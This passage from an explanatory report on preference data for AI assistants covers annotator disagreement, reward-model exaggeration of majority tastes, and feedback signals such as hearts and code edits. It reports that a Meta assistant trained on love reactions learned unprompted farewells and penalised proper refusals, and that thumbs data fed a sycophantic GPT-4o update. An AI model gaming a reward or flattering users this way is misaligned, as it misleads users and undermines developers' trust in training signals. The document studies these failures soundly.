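| Different values | A reply adds that egg farming is cruel, and only one thinks it should | Ask both for their reasons | Decide whose view should count |

The causes of disagreement are hard to tell apart in real data. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict with that of in-house safety experts and found that the two differed on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts help to write the company's guidelines, so they may have noticed violations that the crowd missed. They may also object to things that most people accept. The labels fit both explanations, and Aroyo and colleagues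 say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from error and poor task design.

Homan and colleagues screened for careless annotators by flagging people who finished suspiciously fast, gave every conversation the same label, or disagreed with others unusually often. They then inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone. This matters because a sincere annotator with an uncommon view will also disagree unusually often, and an automatic rule would remove people whom a developer had recruited to broaden the range of views.

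Disagreement also depends on how the developer asks. The graduate students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study judged the same answers one at a time and side by side. Only about a quarter of the cases that produced large disagreements in one format did so in the other, though the same ones should have divided people in both if difficulty alone explained the disagreement. The size of the disagreement on an item was only weakly correlated across formats (0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match), and very few items were ambiguous in both. Combining the labels from both formats only raised agreement on the disputed items from strong disagreement to roughly chance.

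This counts against the common practice of marking some prompts as inherently "subjective" and discarding them. Ordinary inconsistency could again explain some of the mismatch, so a developer that wants to know the causes should ask for reasons and have some annotators repeat some items. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. One annotator preferred an answer about parenting because it said that children develop at their own pace. That sounds like a considered view rather than a slip, which the choice alone wouldn't have shown.

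### What a shared reward model does with a 70/30 split

When taste does divide people, the usual training method exaggerates the majority's lead. Take the earlier example in which 70 of 100 judges prefer a brief film suggestion and 30 prefer a long one. The fitted scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, subject to a penalty for straying from the original model. Li and colleagues give the formula for the model that strikes the best balance between the two. For a pair of answers, it implies

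trained odds = original odds × exp(reward difference/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model was equally likely to write either suggestion and β is 0.1, the trained odds are exp(0.85/0.1), or about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the brief one. The assistant writes it more than 99.9% of the time.

| Penalty weight β | How often the assistant gives the brief suggestion |
|---|---|
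| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

Training also exaggerates a closer split. If 55 people prefer the brief suggestion and 45 the long one, the assistant gives the brief one 88% of the time at β = 0.1. Even if the original model wrote the long suggestion 99 times in 100, training on the 70/30 split would make it write the brief one about 98% of the time.

The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model fits the votes exactly and that training reaches the best balance. In practice developers stop earlier, so real assistants needn't become this uniform. But the penalties can also be weaker than those in the table, such as the 0.02 OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

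Always giving the brief suggestion pleases 70% of users. Setting β at 1, so that the assistant's answers match the split in the votes, might seem fairer, but it pleases fewer people. If the assistant picks the brief suggestion 70% of the time regardless of who is asking, it matches the user's taste with probability (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58. The minority's preferred answer still appears, but at random, and the assistant would need to know something about the particular user to give it to the people who want it.

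### Training and testing on disputed labels

A developer with a fixed budget can collect one judgement on each of many pairs or several judgements on each of fewer pairs. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between annotators matters in the data Meta uses to train its character chatbots for engagement. Three annotators independently judged pairs of replies for how engaging they were. The researchers then built three training sets: one with only the pairs on which all three agreed, one with every label including the conflicting ones, and one with a randomly chosen label for each pair.

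They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. One scores each reply separately, and the other reads both replies together and picks one. They tested both on single, randomly chosen labels and on unanimous labels. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Training labels | Scores separately, single test labels | Scores separately, unanimous test labels | Reads both, single test labels | Reads both, unanimous test labels |
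|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.0 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Unanimous only | 59.0 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| All, with conflicts | 58.9 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| One at random | 60.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 72.5 |

The three training sets worked about equally well. Conflicting labels may do little harm in training because random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs.

The test labels made much more difference. Measured against unanimous labels, training improved the predictions by about four to six points. Measured against single labels, the models that scored replies separately improved by 1.2 points at most, and two of the three didn't improve at all. The models that read both replies gained between 1.5 and 2.4 points, so some improvement still showed with single labels. Nie and colleagues conclude that developers need several judgements of each pair for testing, but that one is enough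 for training. They add that this may not hold for tasks that require factual precision.

Part of the reason is that when annotators split two to one, one of their labels picked at random matches the majority only two-thirds of the time. Even a model that always predicts the majority label would therefore appear wrong on a third of those pairs.

However, keeping only unanimous labels in a test set removes most of the evidence that a minority exists. Suppose taste on some pair divides 70/30. Three randomly chosen annotators will all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, and in 93% of those cases they will pick the majority's choice. A test that uses only these labels measures how well a model predicts the majority, which is a reasonable target for facts but a poor one for style. A developer could use the unanimous labels to check that training has worked and report the results on split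 pairs separately.

### Ways to use conflicting labels

Majority voting works best when annotators disagree because some of them have made errors. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. However, voting requires several labels for each item, and it can't help if the annotators share a mistake. When they disagree because their tastes differ, voting reduces a 70/30 split to a single winner before training begins.

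Some methods keep track of who gave each label. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's reliability while training the model. It treats a label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, weighted by the annotator's reliability. If the model gives one of two labels a probability of 0.8, the predicted probability that an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 chooses that label is (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.77. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.1, it is 0.53, which is close to chance, so that annotator's labels have little effect on training. The method needs only the annotators' identities in addition to the labels, and it works even when each item has a single label.

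On three sets of real crowd labels, it beat the best of the alternatives, which included majority voting, by 2.9 percentage points on average. The researchers had deliberately built the training data from the most and least accurate annotators, so there were many unreliable labels to detect. They also had reference labels to test against, which preference data usually lacks. With preferences, the method could mistake a consistent dissenter for someone who guesses. An annotator who prefers long answers in a group that prefers brief ones might get a low reliability score even though he never made a mistake.

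Other models preserve disagreement by predicting each annotator's labels separately. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models did better than majority voting on subjective tasks. This approach requires enough labels from each person, and the developer still has to decide how to combine the predictions when the assistant can give only one answer.

A developer can set group quotas by recruiting fixed numbers of annotators from each group, or by using jury learning to choose which groups' predicted verdicts count. Kirk and colleagues simulated the effect of recruitment by letting different samples of PRISM participants choose one model for everyone. Larger samples generally made better choices. Letting only American men choose gave a worse result for the American population as a whole than letting a representative sample of the same size choose.

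In one exception, a sample of 100 White Americans did better on average for the whole population than a representative sample of 100, but it left non-White Americans worse off. A developer that looked only at the average would have preferred the all-White sample.

Quotas have other weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the groups, and people in the same group disagree a great deal, as the safety ratings showed. Quotas also can't make one model suit everyone. In the American sample, when the most popular model appeared alongside three others, it was the participant's favourite only 45% of the time.

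Personalisation avoids the need for a single winner. Li and colleagues train a model to learn a profile for each person in the data along with the preferences, and to use a generic profile for anyone it doesn't recognise. For the film suggestion, this could in principle please all 100 people instead of 70. It is a much worse idea for a drug dose, because a user's preference for a wrong answer is no reason to provide it. Personalisation can also harm other people, for example when a user wants help harassing a neighbour.

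Annotators' profiles describe only the annotators, which limits their practical use. A company that has learned exactly how each of its 40 contractors likes films to be suggested still knows nothing about a new user until she provides some evidence about herself.

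## Checking annotators' judgements against users' own

An annotator who judges a response to someone else's request is predicting how that user would judge it, so a developer can test the prediction by asking the user. Agreement among annotators does not replace this test. Several research teams have had users and outsiders judge the same material, though the teams define "user" differently.

### Searchers and outsiders

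Researchers test search engines on fixed collections of queries and documents, in which people have labelled how relevant each document is. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared labels from three groups of judges. Gold judges had written the search topics and were experts in the task. Silver judges were experts who hadn't written the topics, and bronze judges were neither experts nor topic writers. The difference between gold and silver labels therefore shows roughly how much it helps to judge results for one's own question, and the difference between silver and bronze shows how much expertise helps.

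The groups agreed poorly with one another. Changing the judges also changed the search systems' scores and rankings, by small but consistent amounts. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to replace people who know the topic and the task, and that gold judges are preferable.

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reports figures from other studies. When one team had 120 documents from a well-known test collection judged again, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was between 0.24 and 0.52 for crowdworkers and 0.58 for people in a controlled laboratory. In another study, two groups of trained assessors reached only 0.52. Assessors who saw a document a second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time.

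### When disagreement changes the winner

Such disagreement often has little effect on which system ranks best. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which labels from different assessors produced system rankings with a correlation of 0.94. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), which relabelled a newer test set, also found low agreement but stable rankings.

Whether annotators rank assistants in the same order as users depends on the direction of the annotators' mistakes as well as their number. Suppose users prefer assistant A's answer to assistant B's on 550 of 1,000 requests, and annotators match the users' choices 65% of the time. If annotators are equally likely to be wrong whichever answer the user preferred, they will choose A about 515 times. A still leads, but chance could easily produce a lead that small. The developer would need about 11 times as many requests to be as sure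 of the result as with the users' own choices.

Now suppose the mistakes favour B more often than A. B appears to win if more than 200 of the annotators' 350 mistakes favour it. If two-thirds do, perhaps because B writes longer answers, B appears to win by about 567 to 433. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would only make the developer more confident in this wrong result.

There is good reason to expect annotators' mistakes to be systematic. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) found that crowdworkers' labels shifted with fatigue, the time of day and the day of the week, and that workers were biased towards the left side of the screen. A developer can cancel out the left-side bias by randomly swapping the two answers, but this won't correct a misunderstanding of what users want. For example, someone who types a company's name into a search engine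 may want to visit its website. Annotators who don't realise this won't reward a search engine for finding the site.

### Searchers' own labels at Bing

Microsoft treats Bing searchers' own labels as the standard. When Thomas and colleagues ran their experiments there, the company had about 2.5 million pairs of results, from about fifty countries, in which a searcher had rated one result above the other. The searchers had marked results as good, neutral or bad at or close to the time of the search, when they knew what they were looking for and could see the whole page. Many were Microsoft employees and contractors doing their normal searches, so they weren't a random sample of Bing's users.

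The table shows how well different labellers predicted which result the searcher preferred. Accuracy is relative to typical crowdworkers, who had minimal training.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Cost | Labels produced in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowdworkers | Baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowdworkers, with training and close oversight | +19% | 5 times | 1/15 |
| Employees, mainly specialists in measuring search quality | +24% | 8 times | 1/100 |
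| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 times |

Outsiders evidently get better at predicting searchers' judgements with training for it. But Thomas and colleagues don't give the baseline accuracy, so the table doesn't show how close anyone came to those judgements.

GPT-4 also had an advantage, because Microsoft had tested prompts and chosen the one that best matched searchers' labels. The prompt made a large difference in a separate test on public data, where 32 versions gave kappas from 0.20 to 0.64 against the labels of people who had written the topics. Rephrasing the best version gave kappas from 0.50 to 0.72, and the researchers couldn't tell from the wording which phrasing would do well. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a developer using a newer AI judge still needs some users' labels to find out which prompt works.

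The searchers' descriptions of what they needed also helped make the labels accurate. Thomas and colleagues expect labels for ordinary searches, which come without a description, to be less accurate.

### Guessing which image a stranger wanted

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on image generators. They built a web app that showed people two images for any prompt they typed. The user picked one or declared a tie, and the app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The users came from social media, were unpaid and wanted to make images. The test used 500 prompts, each from a different user, with one pair of images per prompt.

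The outsiders, whom the researchers call experts, were the researchers' friends and colleagues. They saw the prompt and the two images and guessed the user's choice. A correct guess earned one point. If only the user or only the guesser called a tie, the guess earned half a point.

| Who or what made the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Random baseline | 56.8% |
| ImageReward, a model trained on crowdworkers' rankings | 61.1% |
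| HPS, a model trained on choices by users of an image-making chat channel | 66.7% |
| Outsiders | 68.0% |
| PickScore, a model trained on other choices from the same app | 70.5% |

The baseline is above 50%, probably because of the ties. Someone who called every pair a tie would get half a point when the user had a preference and a full point when she didn't. The outsiders beat this baseline by only 11.2 percentage points. Kirstain and colleagues attribute the outsiders' difficulty to not knowing what the user had in mind. One prompt in the dataset asks for a "giant, fluffy, ninja teddy bear", and an outsider can't tell whether its writer wanted the bear to look cute or menacing.

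PickScore's lead over the outsiders is only 2.5 points on 500 pairs, which could be due to chance. It still suggests that the outsiders hadn't used all the evidence of users' tastes in the prompt and images, because PickScore was given no more information about the individual user than they were.

ImageReward's low score may be a result of training on the judgements of outsiders, in this case crowdworkers who ranked images by written criteria. It also did worse than the other two models at ranking 45 versions of image generators. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.49 with the users' ranking, compared with 0.67 for HPS and 0.79 for PickScore. However, the three models also differ in design and amount of training data, and PickScore had the advantage of training on data from the app that supplied the test. Kirstain and colleagues leave separating these causes to later work.

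### Taking part in a conversation and reading it afterwards

Outsiders did much worse at judging how a user felt about a whole conversation. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) recruited 39 crowdworkers to chat with GPT-4o or an open Llama model about either an emotional experience of their own or a set topic, such as the piano. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked the conversation. For 96 of the 314 conversations, three outsiders read the transcript and answered the same questions, with instructions to judge as if they were the user.

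The correlation between the outsiders' average rating and the participant's was 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the factual ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. One participant told the assistant how excited she was about moving out west and gave the conversation the lowest possible preference rating, while the outsiders gave it an average of 3.67. She had rated it 5 for consistency, so she wasn't complaining that the assistant made no sense.

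These figures are imprecise because there were only about fifty conversations of each kind. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.40 for emotional conversations and from 0.07 to 0.58 for factual ones. The outsiders also barely agreed with one another, with chance-corrected agreement below 0.25 on every question. An average of three such noisy ratings can't correlate strongly with anything, so some of the gap is probably noise rather than a shared misreading of the participants.

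In the factual conversations, the outsiders' ratings of consistency were a better predictor of how much participants liked the conversation (0.47) than the outsiders' guesses at preference (0.35). With 46 conversations, that difference may well be due to chance. It is worth testing on more data, because outsiders may be more useful reporting what they see in a transcript than imagining being someone else.

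Participants tended to like conversations in which they felt that the assistant spoke as they did. The outsiders' ratings of this similarity did not match the participants' own, with correlations of −0.28 in the emotional conversations and 0.01 in the factual ones. When Numaya and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the similarity, its scores were closer to the outsiders' ratings than to the participants'. A developer that checked this AI judge only against outsiders would overestimate how well it matches users' own judgements.

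The participants were also paid, and most of them presumably had no further use for what the assistant told them. The study therefore shows how taking part in the conversation affects people's judgements, but provides little evidence of how using the answer afterwards would affect them.

### Votes on question-and-answer sites

*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares what language models write when asked for an engaging answer with what readers vote for on Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Quora and Reddit. This comparison involves no annotators, so it doesn't show that annotators misjudge users. The readers aren't usually the person who asked the question, so their votes don't show whether the answer helped that person.

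Zhang and colleagues collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They then asked four language models to write answers aimed at four levels of engagement. When aiming for higher engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. The researchers call this tendency "AI preference", although nobody had to prefer the resulting answers. On the real sites, votes were more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable wording, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning.

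AI judges and readers assessed the same answers. Given four real answers to a question, the four AI judges picked the one with the most votes between 8% and 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Votes also depend on when an answer appeared, who wrote it and how prominently the site displayed it, so even a good judge who saw only the text would often miss the answer with the most votes. But these factors don't readily explain why the AI judges did worse than chance.

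In a separate test, a hundred university students working as paid annotators compared AI answers with real ones, without being told which was which, and chose the one they would rather like or endorse. They preferred the AI answer in 60% of pairs when a model had written it directly, and in 67% after the researchers had revised it to explain less. The students agreed with one another unusually well, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.76.

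But readers on the sites never voted on the AI answers, so the students' choices can't be compared with users' own. The real answers also included unpopular ones by design, and readers might have preferred the AI answer to some of those too. The researchers could have tested the students by asking them to choose between two real answers and comparing their choices with readers' votes.

### How to run a check

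A developer that wants to know how well its own annotators predict its own users can't take the figure from any of these studies, because the material and the people differ too much. It can run a check of its own:

1. Sample real requests from the people the system serves. Include enough from each important group, such as each language or type of task, to report them separately. Requests that annotators made up won't do.
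2. Ask the user to choose between two answers soon after she has used one. The tenant with the broken boiler is a better judge once she has sent her message and had a reply, but if the developer waits a month she may have forgotten what she wanted. She has tried only one of the two drafts, so the developer should also record which one.
3. Give annotators the same two answers and the same context, including the earlier conversation, the date and place, and a sentence from the user about what she needed. Giving a random half of them only the prompt would show how much the context helps.
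4. Show some users the same pair again a few days later, with the sides swapped, and record how often they repeat their choice.
5. Compare the annotators' accuracy with chance and with the best accuracy anyone could achieve. Then check which way the mistakes lean, and whether annotators and users would rank the developer's systems in the same order.

The annotators should follow the guidelines they use for their normal work. If those guidelines tell them to apply company policy, they may disagree with users because they are following it, and the developer should separately ask them to predict the user's choice. The developer should decide how to score ties before seeing any results, since the scoring rule changes the chance level, as it did in Pick-a-Pic.

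### The best accuracy anyone could achieve

Nobody can predict a user's choices perfectly if the user doesn't make the same choice twice. Suppose that on every pair she has a probability p of choosing the answer she leans towards, and that her second choice doesn't depend on her first. She repeats herself if she picks the favoured answer both times or the other answer both times:

repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)²

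If users repeat their choice 80% of the time, solving this for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.8 − 1))/2 = 0.887

The best possible strategy is to always predict the answer the user leans towards, which is right 88.7% of the time. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so the most annotators can gain over guessing is 38.7 points. Annotators who are right 65% of the time gain 15 points, or 39% of that maximum.

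| Users repeat their choice | Best possible accuracy | Share of the possible gain achieved at 65% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 34% |
| 80% | 88.7% | 39% |
| 70% | 81.6% | 47% |
| 60% | 72.4% | 67% |

Agreement of 65% can thus be poor or fairly good, depending on how often users repeat their own choices. A developer who doesn't measure this might blame its annotators for users' indecision. Kirstain and colleagues don't report how often Pick-a-Pic users repeated a choice, so nobody can tell how much better than 68% the outsiders could have done.

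The calculation assumes that every pair is equally uncertain, which is rarely true. At the other extreme, users might be certain about 60% of the pairs and choose at random on the remaining 40%. They would still repeat 80% of their choices, but the best possible accuracy would be 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%, and annotators at 65% would achieve half of the possible gain. Between these extremes, the best possible accuracy lies between 80% and 88.7%, so it is better to report that annotators achieve 39% to 50% of the possible gain. Asking some users about the same pair several times would narrow this range.

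Memory can also distort the repeat rate. A user who remembers her first choice may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes the ceiling look too high and the annotators too weak. If she has since learned that the answer she chose was wrong, she may switch, which makes the ceiling look too low. If the 80% repeat rate comes from only 100 repeated pairs, sampling error means the ceiling could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, even if all pairs are equally uncertain.

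Even careful annotators may be unable to reach the ceiling, because it assumes knowledge of each user's tastes. A model that learns from the user's own past choices has a better chance. Pick-a-Pic labels each choice with an anonymous user number, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these numbers to fit a separate set of preferences for each of the 631 most active users, then tests the predictions on 50 unseen pairs per user. A developer could test whether annotators can also learn a user's taste by showing them a few of that user's earlier choices.

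### Where outsiders should overrule users

A user's choice is good evidence of what she wanted but weak evidence of whether an answer is true. Even Thomas and colleagues, who treat searchers' labels as the gold standard, acknowledge that unreliable results can sway searchers. A father who asks how much medicine to give a feverish child may prefer an answer that states a dose to one that first asks for the child's weight. A pharmacist who prefers the answer that asks for the weight gives the better label, even though it doesn't match the father's choice.

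The developer should have experts check the facts, and should score pairs with a serious factual error separately. Suppose annotators match users on 650 of 1,000 pairs, and experts find a serious factual error in one of the answers in 200 of those 1,000. Annotators and users disagreed on 120 of the 200. Users can also rate highly an answer that is accurate but against their interests, which requires a different kind of test.

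Leaving out all 200 pairs that the experts judged gives an accuracy of 570 out of 800, or 71%, as the measure of how well the annotators predict what users like. Leaving out only the 120 on which annotators and users disagreed would give 650 out of 880, or 74%, but this would count the 80 on which they agreed, including any where both believed the same false answer. The experts' verdicts on the 200 pairs show how often the annotators, and the users, chose the answer with the error.

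## Collecting preference data from an assistant's own users

A developer can ask a few hundred users to compare two answers carefully, but it can't keep interrupting everyone, so for most requests it has to rely on how people react while they use the assistant. These reactions record the user's own preference, so nobody has to guess what a stranger wanted. But they are a mix of actions and statements, and users give most of them before finding out how well the answer works.

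### What each signal shows

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to write a speech for her sister's wedding. She can react to the draft in several ways:

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | She liked something about the draft | What she liked, and whether another draft would have been better |
| Thumbs-down | Something displeased her | What was wrong, unless she adds a comment |
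| Choice between two drafts | Which one she preferred | Whether either was good, and whether she read both |
| Accepting the draft | It seemed worth using, at least as a start | Whether she kept it |
| Editing it | What she wanted instead | Whether she was fixing a fault or had changed her mind |
| Asking again | The draft probably didn't satisfy her | Whether the draft was poor or her request was vague |
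| Correcting the assistant | A particular fault, such as the groom's name | Faults she didn't notice, and whether her correction is right |
| Leaving | She stopped | Whether she had what she needed or had given up |

If a user taps the heart on an assistant's draft of her speech on Tuesday and gives the speech on Saturday, the heart records only how the draft read on a screen. Her edits on Friday night are better evidence of whether the draft works as a speech, because by then she has probably imagined saying it to the guests.

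### How Meta trained an assistant on love reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant partly on what Meta calls love reactions, which are hearts that users can add to a reply by pressing and holding it.

The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. They couldn't observe satisfaction, so they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. If a user's share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still being active were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up replies was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in the share of thumbs-down replies with 7% lower odds.

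This is modest support for the researchers' choice of hearts. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, 8% better odds would raise that to only 31.6%. Ten points is also a very large difference for a reaction that appears on about 0.1% of replies. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but it can't show that whatever earned the hearts made users stay. Staying is itself a measure of engagement. Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy and don't claim to measure satisfaction itself.

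They next built a training set of a million examples, each with a reply, up to ten preceding turns of the conversation, and a label for whether the user had added a heart. At the natural rate, a million replies would include only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share with hearts to 10%, or 100,000 examples. They labelled every reply without a heart as zero. This has the same problem as the unwatched programme, since most people who like a reply don't add a heart.

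The researchers trained a reward model on these labels to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored a randomly chosen hearted reply higher than a randomly chosen unhearted one about 85% of the time.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Because hearts were 100 times as common in the training set as in real use, the reward model's scores are far too high to read as real chances. The correction uses odds. In real use, the odds of a heart are 0.001 to 0.999, or 1 to 999. In the training set they are 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. The resampling therefore multiplied the odds by 999/9 = 111, and dividing by 111 undoes it:

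true odds = [score/(1 − score)]/111

A score of 0.5 means even odds in the training set, which correspond to true odds of 1 to 111, or a probability of about 0.9%.

| Score | True chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The calculation assumes that the model's scores are accurate for the training set, and that Meta sampled at random among the replies with hearts and among those without.

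The correction preserves the ranking of individual replies but can change the ranking of assistants by average score. For example, an assistant that scores 0.9 on one reply and 0.1 on another has the same average score as one that scores 0.5 on both, but the first assistant's true average chance of a heart is 3.8% and the second's is 0.9%.

Average scores still tracked real reactions closely. Han and colleagues took ten earlier versions of the assistant, scored their replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in love reactions when Meta tested it on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. None of the ten had been trained directly for love reactions, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that has been.

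### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta then used three reward models to train three versions of a larger model. The helpfulness and safety reward models were trained on annotators' comparisons and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The love model had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each objective had its own set of prompts. The assistant wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model for that objective picked the best, and training made similar replies more likely.

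Meta compared the three versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts per version. The table combines the results with scores on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
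| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the 28% rise is only from 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval treats every prompt as independent, but one user can send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest weight, but the percentage means little because only differences between scores count. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the drop of 0.25 means that the helpfulness model predicts the new replies would win about 44 in 100 comparisons against the old ones. At the lower weight, the predicted figure is about 48. Safety violations rose by about 1.3 percentage points in both versions. Users rarely add a heart to a refusal, even a proper one, so the love model had learned to give refusals lower scores.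 Filtering the training data barely helped, and Meta relied on the safety model to counter this.

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The love model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it was of little use for factual questions, such as those about tax.

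The version with the highest weight also began saying goodbye for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". In one conversation the user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. People were presumably reacting to the conversation they'd just had, but the reward model could only learn that goodbyes and hearts go together. Both versions trained for hearts also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions.

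Han and colleagues suggest counting the love score only when the helpfulness score is high, which would allow a goodbye where the user expects one, but they hadn't tested this. The lower weight avoided the repeated farewells, but finding a safe weight required trying several. The same kind of signal can cause worse problems than unwanted goodbyes. OpenAI found that thumbs data contributed to a sycophantic update of GPT-4o in 2025.

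### Estimating how carefully a user chose

A choice between two answers is easier to learn from than a heart reaction, because it also shows which answer the user rejected. But a user who wants to get on with her work may click whichever answer is nearer. The developer can't test her with questions it knows the answers to, because she writes the questions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to detect this. The developer takes the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Someone who reads both should pick the stronger model's answer fairly often, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time. If μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model and η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, then

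P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Suppose μ is 0.8. A user with η = 1 picks the stronger model 80% of the time, and one with η = 0 picks it 50% of the time. One choice reveals almost nothing about her, but fifty can reveal a lot. Suppose 80% of users are attentive, with η = 0.98, and the other 20% are casual, with η = 0.2. Their chances of picking the stronger model are then 79.4% and 56%, and Bayes' rule gives these results:

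| Stronger model chosen, out of 50 | Probability that the user is attentive |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3.5% |
| 33 | 50% |
| 36 | 97% |

A developer doesn't know the mix of users in advance, so the method estimates it from the same choices. It starts with a guess about the mix, works out how attentive each user probably is, uses those results to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. The developer can then drop the least attentive users from the data. The method doesn't use the text of the questions or answers.

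A developer can't estimate μ from users' choices alone. A fully attentive user (η = 1) picks the stronger model 60% of the time if μ is 0.6, and so does a user with η = 0.2 if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. Thirty labels would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points if μ is near 0.8, so a careful developer would want more.

The tests used only simulated users. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the careless ones were random. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by one to six percentage points across four set-ups. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because the method couldn't distinguish attentive users from careless ones.

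The method could treat a real user's unusual taste as carelessness, as REALM could with annotators. If the woman with the wedding speech prefers the weaker model's shorter answers, the method might rate her as less attentive than someone choosing at random, even if she reads carefully. The method is safer where the stronger model is better for nearly everyone, as in arithmetic. Attention also varies from one request to the next, and Cai and Li propose estimating it for each comparison in later work.

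### Learning from accepted and edited suggestions

Programmers regularly give their coding assistants preference data without being asked. As they type, the assistant suggests the next few lines, and they accept, change or ignore the suggestion. They also have to use and maintain the resulting code.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab feature on acceptances. In a September 2025 post it described a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If she would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

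0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours a suggestion only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer they didn't want. That is an improvement, but someone looking only at the acceptance rate would think the assistant had become much more useful than it had.

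An acceptance doesn't show whether the programmer kept the code. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that checks the code later. When the assistant makes a suggestion, the system records the text just before and just after the cursor. It treats the edit as unfinished while the programmer keeps working between those two points. When she moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, it takes whatever is now between them as the code she wanted, even if she ignored the suggestion and typed everything herself.

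By then the user may have written twenty lines when a sensible suggestion would have been one line, so a language model cuts her code down to the part she needed at the time. The coding assistant then learns to suggest that part straight away. In production, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

Dong and colleagues call the finished code verified because the programmer is responsible for it. That seems too strong, since people leave bugs in code and abandon half-finished work. But an edit contains much more information than a heart, because it provides a better answer as well as showing that the user was dissatisfied. The method should work less well for the wedding speech, because if she copies the draft into an email and finishes it there, the final version never reaches the assistant.

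### Turning follow-up messages into comparisons

Most people using a chat assistant edit its answers by asking it for changes. A user might write "make it funnier, she hates soppy speeches", which is far more specific than a thumbs-down. But that request is hard to turn into preference data, because the user hasn't compared two answers.

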